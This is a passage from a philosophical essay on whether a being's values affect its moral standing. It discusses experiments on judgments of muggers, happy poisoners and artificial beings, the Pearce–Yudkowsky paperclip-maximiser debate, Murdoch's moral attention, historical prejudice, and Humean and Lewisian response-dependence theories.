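| He mugs your mother instead of a gang member | Rises from 3.34 to 5.33 | No clear change | Falls from 4.79 to 3.57 |

John's motive therefore affected his standing even though it didn't make people want revenge more. The choice of victim also affected his standing, without changing how capable people thought he was. However, people did see the man who mugged their mother as less human on a broader questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether he seemed cold and mechanical. The motive accounted for about 7% of the variation in standing, and the victim for about 13%.

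So bad values lower someone's standing in people's eyes even apart from the wish for revenge, though that wish can lower it further. It is hard to see why wanting revenge should make this difference. John may be slightly nastier if he picks on somebody's mother, but he isn't less of a moral patient because she is your mother.

### Is a happy poisoner happy?

If disapproval affects how much we think someone matters, it might also affect how we see his pleasures. In 2011 Jonathan Phillips and two colleagues described a woman who nearly always felt good and was highly satisfied with her life. People tended to agree that she was happy if she lived a morally good life, and to disagree if she lived a bad one. The effect was very large, with a *d* of 1.6. (This is the gap between two averages, divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.)

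In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tried to explain this. They described characters such as Sarah, a nurse who feels wonderful because she gives sick children vitamins in one version and because she poisons them in the other. The researchers excluded participants who did not accept that the character felt good, seldom felt bad and was satisfied with life. The remaining 269 people still rated the good characters as happier, at 6.34 out of 7 against 5.44 for the bad ones (*d* = 0.66). Results were similar for another 184 people, who saw both versions together, and for academics who study happiness.

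Perhaps people don't like to call an immoral person happy because they see happiness as good. The researchers tested this by showing 125 people a short lecture linking happiness either to creativity and good health or to selfishness and bad health. Those who saw the negative version valued happiness less afterwards, but a character's morals affected how happy they judged the character to be just as much as in the other group.

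Another experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether we see other people's experiences through our own values. Some of its 203 participants said whether a character "is happy", and the others said whether the character "feels good".

| | Morally good life | Morally bad life | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Is happy"** | 6.59 | 5.87 | 0.53 |
| **"Feels good"** | 6.60 | 6.57 | 0.04 |

Disapproval made people more reluctant to call the bad characters' feelings happiness, but they still recognised that the characters felt good. In a similar experiment with 403 people, some participants chose a photograph of a face to show how the character felt, and the character's morals again had no clear effect on their choice.

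However, these stories usually stated how the character felt, which we are seldom told about real people. In the last experiment, with 400 participants, some of the stories left feelings out. Participants then rated the happiness of characters who led bad lives at only 2.20, against 4.65 for those who led good ones. When the stories said that the characters felt good, the ratings were 4.93 and 6.29. Our values seem to affect our judgments of happiness much more when we have to guess what someone feels than when we know.

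Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, doubt that morality is part of what most people mean by "happy". The poisoner and the other villains scored well above the middle of the happiness scale, so on average participants did not deny that these characters were happy. Of the participants who saw both versions of a character, 67% rated the two as equally happy. For the nurse, the figure was about 80%.

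Those who did see a difference often explained it by saying that the bad character must be ill, deluded or secretly miserable. One character, a school janitor, stole from students to buy alcohol, and several people assumed he was an alcoholic. If that was why they called him less happy, they were guessing his state of mind, not applying a moral test.

Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote stories about immoral people whose societies accepted their conduct. Some participants read about Simon, who owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s, where his slaves live in harsh conditions and often suffer cruel treatment. Simon is cheerful and sleeps well, and participants compared him with Bernard, an equally cheerful doctor. Other participants compared a warrior who tortures outsiders with a trader who treats them kindly. The 164 participants thought the bad men were far worse people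 (*d* = 1.85) but only slightly less happy (*d* = 0.35), and about four in five gave both men the same score for happiness. When asked directly what "happy" ought to mean, about four in five again said that it had nothing to do with being good.

Research described by the Cognitive Science Society may explain why the two sets of results differ. It suggests that Americans think happiness requires inner harmony, which they doubt that wicked people usually have. If they believe that a bad person is at peace, they will call him happy. In later experiments about respectable wrongdoers, most people granted that such a man was happy and well off but still denied that he had a good life.

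None of this shows whether people think the poisoner's happiness has any value. Someone could give her 7 out of 7 and still agree with Moore that her delight makes the world worse.

### Choosing which machine to harm

Real animals and people have bodies and histories as well as values, and an experimenter who changes one thing at a time can't easily tell which matters most. A conjoint experiment changes many things at once. Market researchers use the method to find out, for example, whether phone buyers care more about the battery or the camera. They show people pairs of imaginary phones with randomly chosen features and ask which they would buy. Because the features vary independently, phones with good cameras are no more likely than others to have good batteries, so if people choose them more often, the cameras must be the reason.

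Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used this method with 1,163 Americans. Each participant saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven features from a list of 11. Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent".

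The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose to spare a being, averaged over everything else in the descriptions. Unless otherwise noted, each figure compares "to a great extent" with "not at all".

| Feature | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | +18.4 |
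| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
| Has a human-like body, compared with no body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12.2 |
| Uses human language | +11.3 |
| Acts without human control | +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | +9.1 |
| Is highly intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | +8.4 |

People were also 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one made for companionship.

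Since people had to choose one being from each pair, the average chance of being chosen was 50%. An effect of 23.7 points means that people chose beings with no moral judgement roughly 38% of the time and those with a great deal of it roughly 62% of the time. That difference is substantial, but many people still chose a machine with no moral judgement because of its other features.

Ladak and colleagues count moral judgement, cooperation and both of the emotional features as "prosocial", meaning roughly that they help a machine get on well with people. They suggest that people find AI threatening, and so give it their full concern only if it seems to mean well. This fits the finding about dogs, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A machine that expresses emotions might be expressing rage, and people may have chosen it because they thought it could feel, not because it seemed friendly.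 A machine could also act on moral judgements very different from ours, as an inquisitor does, although most participants probably imagined one whose judgements were more agreeable. And the least friendly machine was merely uncooperative, so the experiment didn't test how much concern people would show for one that hated them.

The method also cannot show that people think machines matter, because someone who would not mind putting either being through a shredder still has to say which would be worse.

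More recent work has focused on whether an AI can feel. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that people's moral concern for a being is closely linked to whether they think it is sentient, but warns that they might still withhold concern from sentient AIs or give it to ones that feel nothing. In an experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), 123 people read about a sentient AI called Corion and 133 read about a version that was not sentient. The researchers took separate measures of how people thought others should treat Corion and how much harm they expected from it. Separate measures would be a good way to find out whether fear explains the results of Ladak and colleagues, but this experiment varied what Corion could feel and not what it wanted, since everyone read the same account of its working day. A version in which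 Corion felt just as much but wished people ill would come closer to the question the reader asked in 2018.

### Should we trust these judgements?

Experiments like these measure how people judge who matters, and a majority can be wrong about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* notes that some philosophers reply to such research that people's failure to make the right judgement does not refute a moral theory. The mugger could still have had full moral status even if every participant had given him a 1.

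But the findings might give us a reason to doubt our own judgement. Even if we feel quite sure that a hateful being counts for less, the experiments suggest that we might feel this way whether or not it is true. People lower a being's standing for reasons that can't plausibly affect it, such as whether a dog threatens humans or other dogs, or whose mother a being robbed. They are also readier to spare a machine that looks human. And they credit an animal with less of a mind once they learn that someone is going to eat it, even though the plan to eat it doesn't change its mental abilities.

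The best reply is that every moral judgement has some psychological cause, including the judgement that pain is bad. Finding the cause discredits a judgement only if the cause has nothing to do with whether the judgement is true. We can all agree that whose mother John mugged is irrelevant, but people disagree about whether his cruelty is. Kant and Rawls both thought that a capacity for morality affects what we owe a being, and no survey could show that they were mistaken. Participants may also have been answering a sensible question about what John deserves, or how much force we may use to stop him. If so, they were not mistaken to give the mugger a lower score.

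This reply seems right about the mugger's motive, but it doesn't justify the judgements that depend on whose mother he robbed. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of judgement by showing people both versions of a story and seeing whether they stand by the difference. When Phillips and colleagues did this with happiness, the difference remained, though mostly because of a minority. The same test would be worth trying with moral standing. Many people might say on reflection that a man who mugs for fun deserves less compassion than one who mugs for food. Presumably far fewer would say it is less wrong to burn him with a cigarette because the woman he robbed was their own mother.

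## Does noticing that a being matters already require certain values?

People who gave the mugger a low score for moral standing had only read about him. If they could feel a cigarette burn exactly as he would, some might score him higher.

The reader in 2018 said that our values determine our perception of moral worth. Some philosophers think that perception can also change our values, because if we grasp someone's suffering fully enough, we can't help being against it, whatever our values were before. If so, a being with no kindness to begin with could notice that others matter just by understanding them.

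### Could Caligula understand his victims?

*Suffering is bad* (2023) defends this claim even for a sadist. It imagines a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who knows exactly how his victims feel and enjoys it, and argues that there could be no such person. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If you welcome your own suffering, or merely stop minding it, you suffer less. So you can't have a particular experience of suffering at full strength without being against it.
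2. To understand fully what someone else is going through, you must have a similar experience yourself, at least in vivid imagination, and take it as a picture of theirs.
3. Caligula therefore can't enjoy his victim's suffering while he fully understands it, because his enjoyment would make his picture of it too mild.

The second step relies on an example from Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows all the physics and biology of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees a blue sky, and to lose something if she later forgets how it looked.

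Suppose the victim's misery is −10 and Caligula imagines it accurately, at −10. If he then takes 4 units of delight in it, his own state of mind is −6, which is not what his victim feels.

This assumes that Caligula's whole mood has to match his victim's, but people can usually tell their own feelings from the ones they are imagining. A nurse who pictures a patient's agony while enjoying a chocolate might be at −9, and we wouldn't say that the chocolate had made her misunderstand him. The paper's reply is that feelings within a single mind always mix, and that if Caligula kept his picture separate from the rest of his mind, only a part of him would understand. Hardly anyone could meet this standard for understanding. Someone who donates to famine relief usually isn't imagining starvation as she does it. If she can notice that starving people matter without fully understanding how they feel,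 Caligula's lack of full understanding can't be the only thing wrong with him.

### Pearce, Yudkowsky and the paperclips

A similar disagreement arose in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an online guide to perfectly rational choice, co-written by a user called crazy88. In one of its examples, Jane has to choose between a hamburger and monkfish without knowing how good the chef is. David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, objected that Jane was irrational because she ignored the cow, whose wish not to have its throat cut was far stronger than her wish for a burger. He compared her to a slave-owner who knows that her slaves want freedom more than she wants comfort, but puts her own wish first because it is the only one she can feel.

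Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that a paperclip maximiser could know that people hate torture, and exactly why, and still care only about paperclips. He could understand such a machine without wanting paperclips himself, so he saw no reason why it would need to want happiness to understand us.

HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects Pearce's side of the argument. He held that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. He accepted that psychopaths can be very good at predicting other people and that they know their victims suffer. But he argued that a bully who enjoys someone's panic misunderstands it, because panic isn't enjoyable. He compared the bully's mistake to the effect of stimulating a part of the brain that makes everything seem funny. You might then laugh as your child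 drowned, and the drowning itself would seem funny to you.

Pearce also pointed to mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He thought that if a psychopath could represent everybody's experiences as vividly as his own, hurting another person would be like hurting himself.

Yudkowsky thought Pearce had mistaken a feature of his own mind for a feature of happiness. When happiness seems desirable in itself, he said, our brains are registering their own motivation to pursue it. So when we imagine another mind that understands happiness, we imagine it sharing that motivation. Another commenter parodied Pearce's argument by saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips has failed to understand their appeal.

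Pearce answered the parody by arguing that if a man came to adore paperclips, his brain's reward system would be responsible, and that if drugs blocked that system, he would see only bits of wire. Agony, Pearce argued, does not depend on that system to seem bad. This is a good reply about human enthusiasts, but Yudkowsky's machine never enjoyed paperclips. It works out which action will lead to the most paperclips and takes that action.

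Pearce and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seems about what the machine would do. Pearce agreed that a machine without feelings might turn cows and people into paperclips, but he denied that it would know everything, because it would not understand what it was doing to them. For Yudkowsky, knowledge means narrowing down what the world could be like, so a machine that could predict every scream would have nothing left to learn.

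### Two questions about agony

A third participant thought they were running two questions together. The first is whether the way a state feels can be separated from its power to motivate. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no wish to be rid of it. The second is whether you have to have a feeling yourself to know everything about it.

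| | Full knowledge requires having the feeling | Full knowledge doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| **The feeling always motivates** | Anyone who fully knows agony has some motive against it | A machine can know that agony moves everyone who feels it, and remain unmoved |
| **The feeling can occur without the motive** | A machine would have to feel agony to know it fully, but might not mind | Neither knowing agony nor feeling it guarantees a motive |

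Pearce needs both questions answered in his favor, which puts him in the top left-hand box. His answer to the first is fairly strong if he limits it to suffering, which, unlike mere pain, seems to involve wanting something to be different. The second question is harder. Some philosophers say that Mary learns a new fact when she sees the sky, and others say that she only gains an ability, such as being able to picture blue. If she only gains an ability, Yudkowsky's machine could know all the facts about agony without feeling any.

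Suppose Pearce is right that the machine has to feel agony to understand ours, and that it would want the agony to stop. It might still only want to stop its own. If I feel your toothache, I have a reason to get rid of the feeling, but I might do that by leaving the room rather than helping you. The motive might also belong to a part of the machine that doesn't control what the machine does. If it understood us by running a detailed simulation of a person in pain, the simulated person would be desperate for the pain to end, while the rest of the machine kept bending wire.

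The philosopher Colin Marshall tried to connect feeling a pain with caring about the one who has it. His 2018 book *Compassionate Moral Realism*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes two men who come across a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, who wants to help, while Rupert looks on with cool curiosity. Marshall thinks Rahman is "in touch" with the wombat's pain and therefore grasps something about the world that Rupert misses, much as a colour-blind person misses the red of a rose.

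But suppose that Rahman's companion is a third man, Ruphurt, who feels excruciating pain in his own leg, as if he had stepped in the trap. His experience is more like the wombat's than Rahman's is, yet it gives him no particular wish to help. Marshall says that Ruphurt isn't in touch with the wombat's pain because he feels it in the wrong place. He compares Ruphurt to a woman who can see colours only at the tip of her nose. When she faces a red rose, she sees the right shade of red, but on her nose.

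The reviewer isn't convinced, because if Ruphurt also believes the trap feels this way to the wombat, he seems to understand its pain at least as well as Rahman does. The reviewer also cites research in which the emotions that led people to help were often slightly pleasant, so real helpers may not share much of the pain. That seems a serious problem for Pearce too. A vivid sense of someone's pain will move a person who is already inclined to treat it as a reason to help, but it is much less clear that this sense would create the inclination.

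### M changes her mind about D

Julius King, a character in Iris Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), is extremely perceptive about other people. He notices their vanity at once and uses it to hurt them. Murdoch, who was also a philosopher, thought moral perception required more than this kind of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* quotes her description of what is needed, "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She called it attention, a word she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil.

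Her best-known example is about a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. His wife, D, strikes her as common, rude and tiresomely childish. M behaves perfectly and lets none of this show. D then moves abroad or dies, so M can no longer treat her well or badly. But it occurs to M that she may be snobbish and jealous, and she makes herself think about D again. Over time she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and "delightfully youthful".

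Murdoch thought that M had done something morally important, even though her behaviour never changed. Murdoch asks us to suppose that the new view is the truer one, while admitting that M could have been fooling herself. M's values affected both views. Snobbery and jealousy made D look vulgar to her, and a wish to be fair made her look again. M never started with a neutral view of D and then added an opinion.

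On this account, M has to see that another person is as real as she is. Murdoch thought fantasy gets in the way of this more than selfishness does. M had mistaken a character she invented for her daughter-in-law. We may not notice that somebody needs a second look, or we may try to look and drift back to our grievances.

Franz Stangl, who commanded the Treblinka death camp, showed the same failure. He told the journalist Gitta Sereny in 1971 that he had rarely seen his victims as individuals. He saw them as a huge mass and called them cargo. He knew that they were human beings and that they were about to die, so he can't have lacked the relevant facts.

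### Kindness as a way of seeing

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), which drew on Murdoch, John McDowell wrote that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires, and he called this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He doubted that any set of rules could replace it. For example, teasing one friend about her driving test may cheer her up, while the same joke would humiliate another, and a kind person can tell how each would take it without consulting a rule.

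In later work, McDowell suggested that an outsider who couldn't see the point of a moral word might be unable to predict how people would apply it to new cases. If so, a being with no idea why anyone values kindness might struggle to pick out kind acts. But someone can see the point of a value without sharing it. A skilled conman can know what his victim will find kind without valuing kindness himself, and an anthropologist can learn what a village counts as sacrilege without believing in its gods.

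McDowell also thought that anyone who saw a situation just as a virtuous person sees it would be moved to act. One objection is that many people know a remark was cruel and don't care. The philosopher Kieran Setiya replies on Murdoch's behalf that there are two ways of knowing what a word means, and that someone can use "cruel" correctly but lack the deeper understanding that would move them.

This may be true, but it could also become circular. If our only evidence that a man lacks the deeper understanding is that he doesn't care, then saying he doesn't care because he lacks it explains nothing. We need some other sign that he lacks it. Callous people often do show one, such as not noticing who has gone quiet at the dinner table, but Julius King, though callous, would notice before anyone else.

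Lawrence Blum's "Moral Perception and Particularity" (1991) gives a more everyday example. John and Joan are sitting on a train near a woman who is standing with two full shopping bags. John sees her but doesn't notice that she is uncomfortable, while Joan notices straight away. Neither has yet considered whether to offer a seat, and John may not hold any false belief. If someone pointed out the woman's discomfort, he would probably agree at once and stand up.

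John and Joan might have the same principles, but Joan has a habit of noticing how other people are getting on, which is a practical form of inclusive concern. So noticing takes values in at least one ordinary sense. Still, John can find out by being told, and knowing may be enough to get him out of his seat.

### Fellow creatures

In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), Cora Diamond argues that philosophers who defend animals by listing their capacities leave out how we see one another. We don't eat people who die in car accidents, even though their flesh may be good to eat and they no longer need it. We refrain because we have learned to see a human being as something one doesn't eat, not because we have checked anyone's capacities. Diamond thinks we can also come to see an animal as a "fellow creature", by which she means something like company in life, and that biological facts don't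 settle whether we should.

Diamond discusses an episode from the Spanish Civil War in which George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had gone to Spain to shoot Fascists, but he saw the man holding up his trousers as a fellow creature, and he didn't fire. He hadn't learned anything new about the man's capacities, and the soldier may well have hated him. When a being hates us, we tend to watch for what it might do next, and it can take an accident like this to make us wonder what its life is like.

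Alice Crary applies a similar thought to minds in *Inside Ethics* (2016). She thinks we can't finish working out what an animal thinks and feels before we start asking whether this matters morally, although philosophers often assume that we should settle the first question beforehand, in neutral terms. To recognise that a dog's crouch is fear, we need some idea of what is important in a dog's life, and we may need moral imagination to get it. Crary still regards the dog's fear as an objective fact, because she thinks something can be real even if we couldn't describe it after setting aside all our attitudes.

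It is hard to know how far noticing what a being feels depends on caring about it. A man who trains dogs by beating them may be an excellent judge of when they are afraid, because he controls them through fear. He has spent a lot of time with dogs and has a strong interest in what they feel, and neither requires him to wish them well. But he may miss feelings that are of no use to him, such as loneliness.

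### How there can be something to see

Philosophers who treat moral perception as a kind of sensitivity hold that even if we need certain values to see a being's worth, it doesn't follow that our values create that worth. A judge who doesn't care about being fair, for example, will listen badly to a witness she dislikes. She needs to want to be fair in order to hear him properly, but her wanting this doesn't determine whether he is telling the truth.

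Murdoch's own view seems stronger than this. Mason (2023), in *Reconceiving Murdochian Realism*, argues that for Murdoch truth and reality are themselves ethical ideas, and that being realistic about something means doing it justice. On this reading, seeing D accurately is the same as seeing her justly, so M became fair and accurate at the same time. That explains why M's values can shape how she sees D without distorting it. It will not persuade someone who thinks accuracy and fairness are separate, and who wants to know why M's kinder adjectives fit the evidence any better than the old ones.

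The usual comparison is with colour vision. A colour-blind man can't see that a berry is red, but it is still red. Similarly, someone might need the right sensibility to see that a wombat matters, but the wombat could matter whether or not he has it.

But people with normal sight can prove that they see a difference between red and green. Opticians use cards covered in coloured dots, on which most people can read a number that many colour-blind people can't. Someone who doubts the difference can test people with normal sight separately and find that they all read the same number. Nobody has made a test like this for moral worth. People also agree about colours, in good light, far more than they agree about whether pigs matter morally. And seeing that a being matters is supposed to give us a reason not to hurt it, whereas seeing that a berry is red doesn't call for any particular reaction.

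Expertise may be a better comparison, because it takes training and experts can disagree. A radiologist sees a tumour where a first-year student sees a smudge, and she may not be able to explain how. We trust her because surgeons have operated on many of her patients and found tumours where she said they were.

We can check some moral perceptions in this way. Joan can ask the woman on the train whether she would like to sit down. If M still met D, she could find out whether D was being rude or was only nervous. But these checks only show what someone feels or intends. Neither they nor surgery could confirm that the woman's aching arms matter morally. Murdoch and Crary would say that we can't neatly separate what she feels from whether it matters, since to recognise a discomfort is already to recognise something that calls for relief. It seems that way to most of us, but presumably wouldn't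 to the paperclip maximiser.

### A trained eye or a prejudice?

Prejudice can feel just like insight to the person who has it. M was once quite sure that D was vulgar. If M had been a doting mother-in-law from the start, and D a bully, M might have looked at her lovingly and mistaken the bullying for high spirits.

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in the American South, published a report on the diseases of black people. He said one of them, "drapetomania", caused slaves to run away. Another, he said, made them careless at work and apparently insensible to pain when punished. For this he advised washing the patient, slapping oil into the skin with a leather strap, and then putting him to hard labour in the fresh air. Cartwright had medical training, a technical vocabulary and decades of practice, and he thought he could see what laymen had missed.

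Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, described a different mistake in his *Narrative* of 1845. In the North he was astonished to meet people who took slaves' singing as proof of their happiness. Slaves, he said, sang most when they were most unhappy. These Northerners weren't necessarily cruel, and some may have been glad to think that the slaves were content, but they misunderstood the songs they heard.

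In *Empathy vs Compassion*, Bollen and Marshall (2024) draw a distinction that applies to this mistake. As they use the words, compassion is directed at the other person and usually includes a wish to relieve their pain, but it doesn't involve checking whether you have understood them. Empathy involves comparing your own reaction with what the other person is actually going through. Someone who felt warmly towards the singers would still have needed to ask one of them what the songs were about.

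Cartwright could have asked people who had escaped slavery why they ran away, and hundreds were able to tell him. Instead he called running away a disease, drapetomania, treating the best evidence that slaves wanted to be free as a symptom. His diagnosis also suited the men who paid him. When a way of seeing people benefits those who hold it and lets them dismiss whatever those people say for themselves, it is reasonable to suspect prejudice.

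Spending more time with people doesn't always help someone see that they matter. Douglass remembered that Sophia Auld, his master's wife in Baltimore, had never had a slave before he arrived. At first she treated him as she thought one human being should treat another, and began to teach him to read. Her husband stopped the lessons. As she got used to owning someone, she became harsher than her husband, and would rush at Douglass in a fury if she caught him with a newspaper.

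Blum criticises Murdoch for overlooking this kind of influence. Murdoch blamed our private fantasies for most of our blindness, but people also absorb stereotypes of race and class from those around them, often without noticing. M, for example, would have learned her snobbery from others. Blum (2022), in *Notes to Iris Murdoch*, adds that an ideology can also blind people. Those who believe that everyone gets the position they deserve may find it hard to see either the rich or the poor as they are. Bridget Clarke replies that Murdoch's idea of attention leaves room for examining one's own view of others, including the parts that came from society. This is fair, since M did notice her own snobbery, but a prejudice is harder to notice when all your friends share it.

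Evidence can sometimes reveal pain that people have failed to notice, even in beings who can't speak for themselves. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with very little anaesthetic because they worried that the drugs were dangerous, and many also believed that babies scarcely felt pain. In 1987 the doctor K. J. S. Anand and his colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had a much smaller stress response and fewer complications afterwards. Many parents with no medical training could have told the surgeons that babies feel pain.

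Checks like these can expose a false belief about what someone feels, or a motive for not looking. They would reveal neither in Pearce's slave-owner, who already accepts that her slaves long to be free and want this more than she wants her comforts. She could listen to everything Douglass said, agree with all of it, and keep her slaves. Pearce would tell her that she still hasn't understood. Yudkowsky would say that she might understand perfectly well and that this makes her frightening.

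## Do our values make a being matter, or only let us notice that it does?

If a slave-owner can understand everything about her slaves and still not care, perhaps people matter only to those who happen to care about them. The reader in 2018 may have meant something like this in writing that our values "determine our perception of moral worth". But the remark could mean any of three things:

- Our values cause our judgements about who matters. If we cared about different things, we would make different judgements.
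- Only our values can justify those judgements. When somebody keeps asking why a dog's pain matters, we end up appealing to something we care about.
- A being's worth consists in our valuing it. If we stopped, it would have none.

Our values plainly cause many of our judgements, but this doesn't show that worth consists in being valued, just as a judge's wish to be fair doesn't decide whether a witness is telling the truth. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, draws the same distinction for morality as a whole. He thinks creatures with no benevolence would never have developed moral rules, and could not act on moral grounds even if they were taught the rules. It doesn't follow that our benevolent feelings make cruelty wrong.

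Even if only our values could justify our judgements about which beings matter, it would not follow that our values make those beings matter. Similarly, historians' beliefs about the Battle of Hastings rest almost entirely on old documents and the Bayeux Tapestry, but the battle happened independently of those sources.

Even if a being's worth consists in our valuing it, the being needn't share our values, because we can value things that have no values at all, as a collector values clocks. To conclude that it must, we would have to assume that we value only beings that share our values, and people who love their cats are unlikely to believe that. A sect might care only about its own members, but that would be a fact about the sect and not a consequence of any theory of value.

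Whether our values create moral worth is therefore a separate question from whether a being must share them to have it. Imagine that in 2090 a virus makes everyone permanently indifferent to dogs, so that a howling dog bothers people no more than a squeaky gate. The dogs haven't changed, and a broken leg hurts them as much as before. In Ann's formula, the weight people give to a dog's welfare might fall from 0.2 to 0. An injury that lowers a dog's welfare by 10 units would then count as 0 in their valuations instead of −2, though the dog would still lose 10. Would dogs have stopped mattering?

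### Hume, Street and Caligula

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asks his readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the vice in it. He says they will find motives and passions, but they won't find the vice until they look inside themselves and discover a feeling of disapproval. He compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which many philosophers of his time took to be perceptions in the mind.

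This is an early form of subjectivism. If judging that a dog's suffering matters partly means caring about it, that explains why people who think dogs matter tend to look after them. It would be odd to be convinced that a dog's suffering mattered and feel no inclination to help, whereas a person can learn the distance to the moon without wanting to do anything about it.

Hume didn't think that our feelings at a given moment settle the question. We may be fonder of our own faithful servant than of Marcus Brutus, he says, without concluding that the servant has the finer character. We correct for knowing one of them and only having read about the other. Modern subjectivists make a similar correction by asking what someone's attitudes would be after reflection. If a man kicks a dog because he thinks its yelp is a mechanical reflex, even a subjectivist can point out his mistake. But if he knows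 all about dogs, reflects carefully and still doesn't care, a subjectivist can't say that he has overlooked their worth.

Sharon Street, who defends a modern form of Hume's view, accepts this result in a much worse case. Allan Gibbard invented a Caligula whose only aim is for other people to suffer as much as possible. The earlier argument that nobody could fully grasp his victims' agony and enjoy it doesn't rule this man out, because he doesn't have to enjoy anything. He has his facts right, and his values are consistent. Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, so she concludes that this Caligula has every reason to torture people.

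Most readers find that hard to accept. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street argues that our reactions to such characters are unreliable until we have imagined them in detail. The historical Caligula is no guide, since he is said to have doted on his horse. The coherent Caligula could have no favourite horse or sister, except as a means to more suffering, and would never lack the motivation to cause it. He begins to seem more like a member of another species than a wicked man who has missed something. His reason to torture people doesn't give us a reason to let him, and because our reasons depend on our own values, we have every reason to lock him up.

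A commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), who was undecided about Street's theory, took her to be separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. On this reading, we could call Caligula's torture immoral and still accept that he has no reason, all things considered, to stop. But people who call torture wrong generally suppose that the torturer ought to take its wrongness into account.

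Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks that reason commits anyone who values anything to valuing humanity. If she is right, Caligula is incoherent after all. Street denies that merely valuing something commits anyone to valuing humanity. It is hard to find a contradiction in a man who wants only for other people to suffer.

A subjectivist's answer about the dogs depends on whose attitudes count. If only the people alive in 2090 count, and their indifference would survive reflection, dogs no longer matter. Street's view allows a better answer. The suffering of those dogs is bad by our current values, which give us a reason to stop the virus before it spreads, even though the values of the people who have caught it give no reason to set a dog's broken leg. But there is no further standpoint from which to decide which judgement is correct.

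### What we would value under ideal conditions

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, gives a more exact account, in which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then has to explain, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

Nolan (2021) sets out Lewis's answers in *What Would Lewis Do?*. Lewis described his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. A man who feels nothing for his dying father but wishes he cared values his father's comfort, even though he doesn't yet desire it. The ideal conditions for valuing something are those in which we imagine it as fully and vividly as we can.

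Philosophers call a theory of this type response-dependent, because it defines a property by the responses that property produces. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) gives the general form, on which an act is wrong if any being of a certain sort would disapprove of it when considering it under certain conditions. A full theory has to specify the sort of being and the conditions. Vallentyne sees why people like the idea. It connects right and wrong with what somebody cares about, so we needn't believe in mysterious commands built into the universe. It also allows that we could all be mistaken, since it's possible that none of us is in the right conditions to judge.

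Koons thinks such theories get the explanation backwards. Nearly everyone could agree that informed and decent people would disapprove of cruelty. But response-dependence theorists have to say that this disapproval makes cruelty wrong, rather than that people disapprove because cruelty is wrong. Plato raised a similar puzzle about the gods and piety in the *Euthyphro*.

Koons also doubts that people share a single response to wrongdoing that a theory could use. After Chinese soldiers killed nearly everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk said he was deeply sad about the stain on the soldiers' souls, not about losing his companions. Others would have been furious or disgusted. None of these reactions seems incorrect, and we feel anger and disgust about plenty of things that aren't immoral. To Koons, this suggests that people are reacting in different ways to a wrong that was already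 there. The argument works best against theories based on a single emotion. It is weaker against Lewis, who relies on what we would desire to desire, because the monk and the furious onlooker presumably both wish the massacre hadn't happened.

Lewis's ideal conditions would help the dogs if people had become indifferent through ignorance. Someone who had forgotten that dogs feel pain might care again after imagining it vividly. But the virus may leave people able to picture a dog's agony perfectly and still not want to want it to stop. On the simplest version of Lewis's theory, dogs would then cease to be worth caring about. Lewis saw this difficulty, and wrote in a passage that Koons quotes that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above all else, and it seems wrong to say that they would then have been valuable.

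### Fixing the standard

The usual remedy, which philosophers call rigidification, is to fix the standard by the attitudes we actually have. A made-up kingdom shows how it works.

In one imaginary kingdom, people measure things by the king's foot. King Otto's foot is 30 centimetres long, so a 180-centimetre table is 6 feet long. Then Otto dies and his son Karl, whose foot is only 25 centimetres long, becomes king. If "foot" means the length of the reigning king's foot, the table is now 7.2 feet long, though the table itself hasn't changed. If "foot" instead means the length that Otto's foot actually had, the table is still 6 feet long, and it would have been 6 feet long even if Otto had lost both feet.

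We can treat the dogs in the same way:

1. We start with our actual responses. When people as they are now vividly imagine a dog in pain, they care about it.
2. We find the feature of the dog that they are responding to. Let us say it is the dog's capacity to suffer.
3. We let "matters" stand for having that feature, whoever is or isn't responding to it.
4. We turn to 2090. Nobody responds to the dogs' suffering any longer, but the dogs can still suffer, so they still have the feature.
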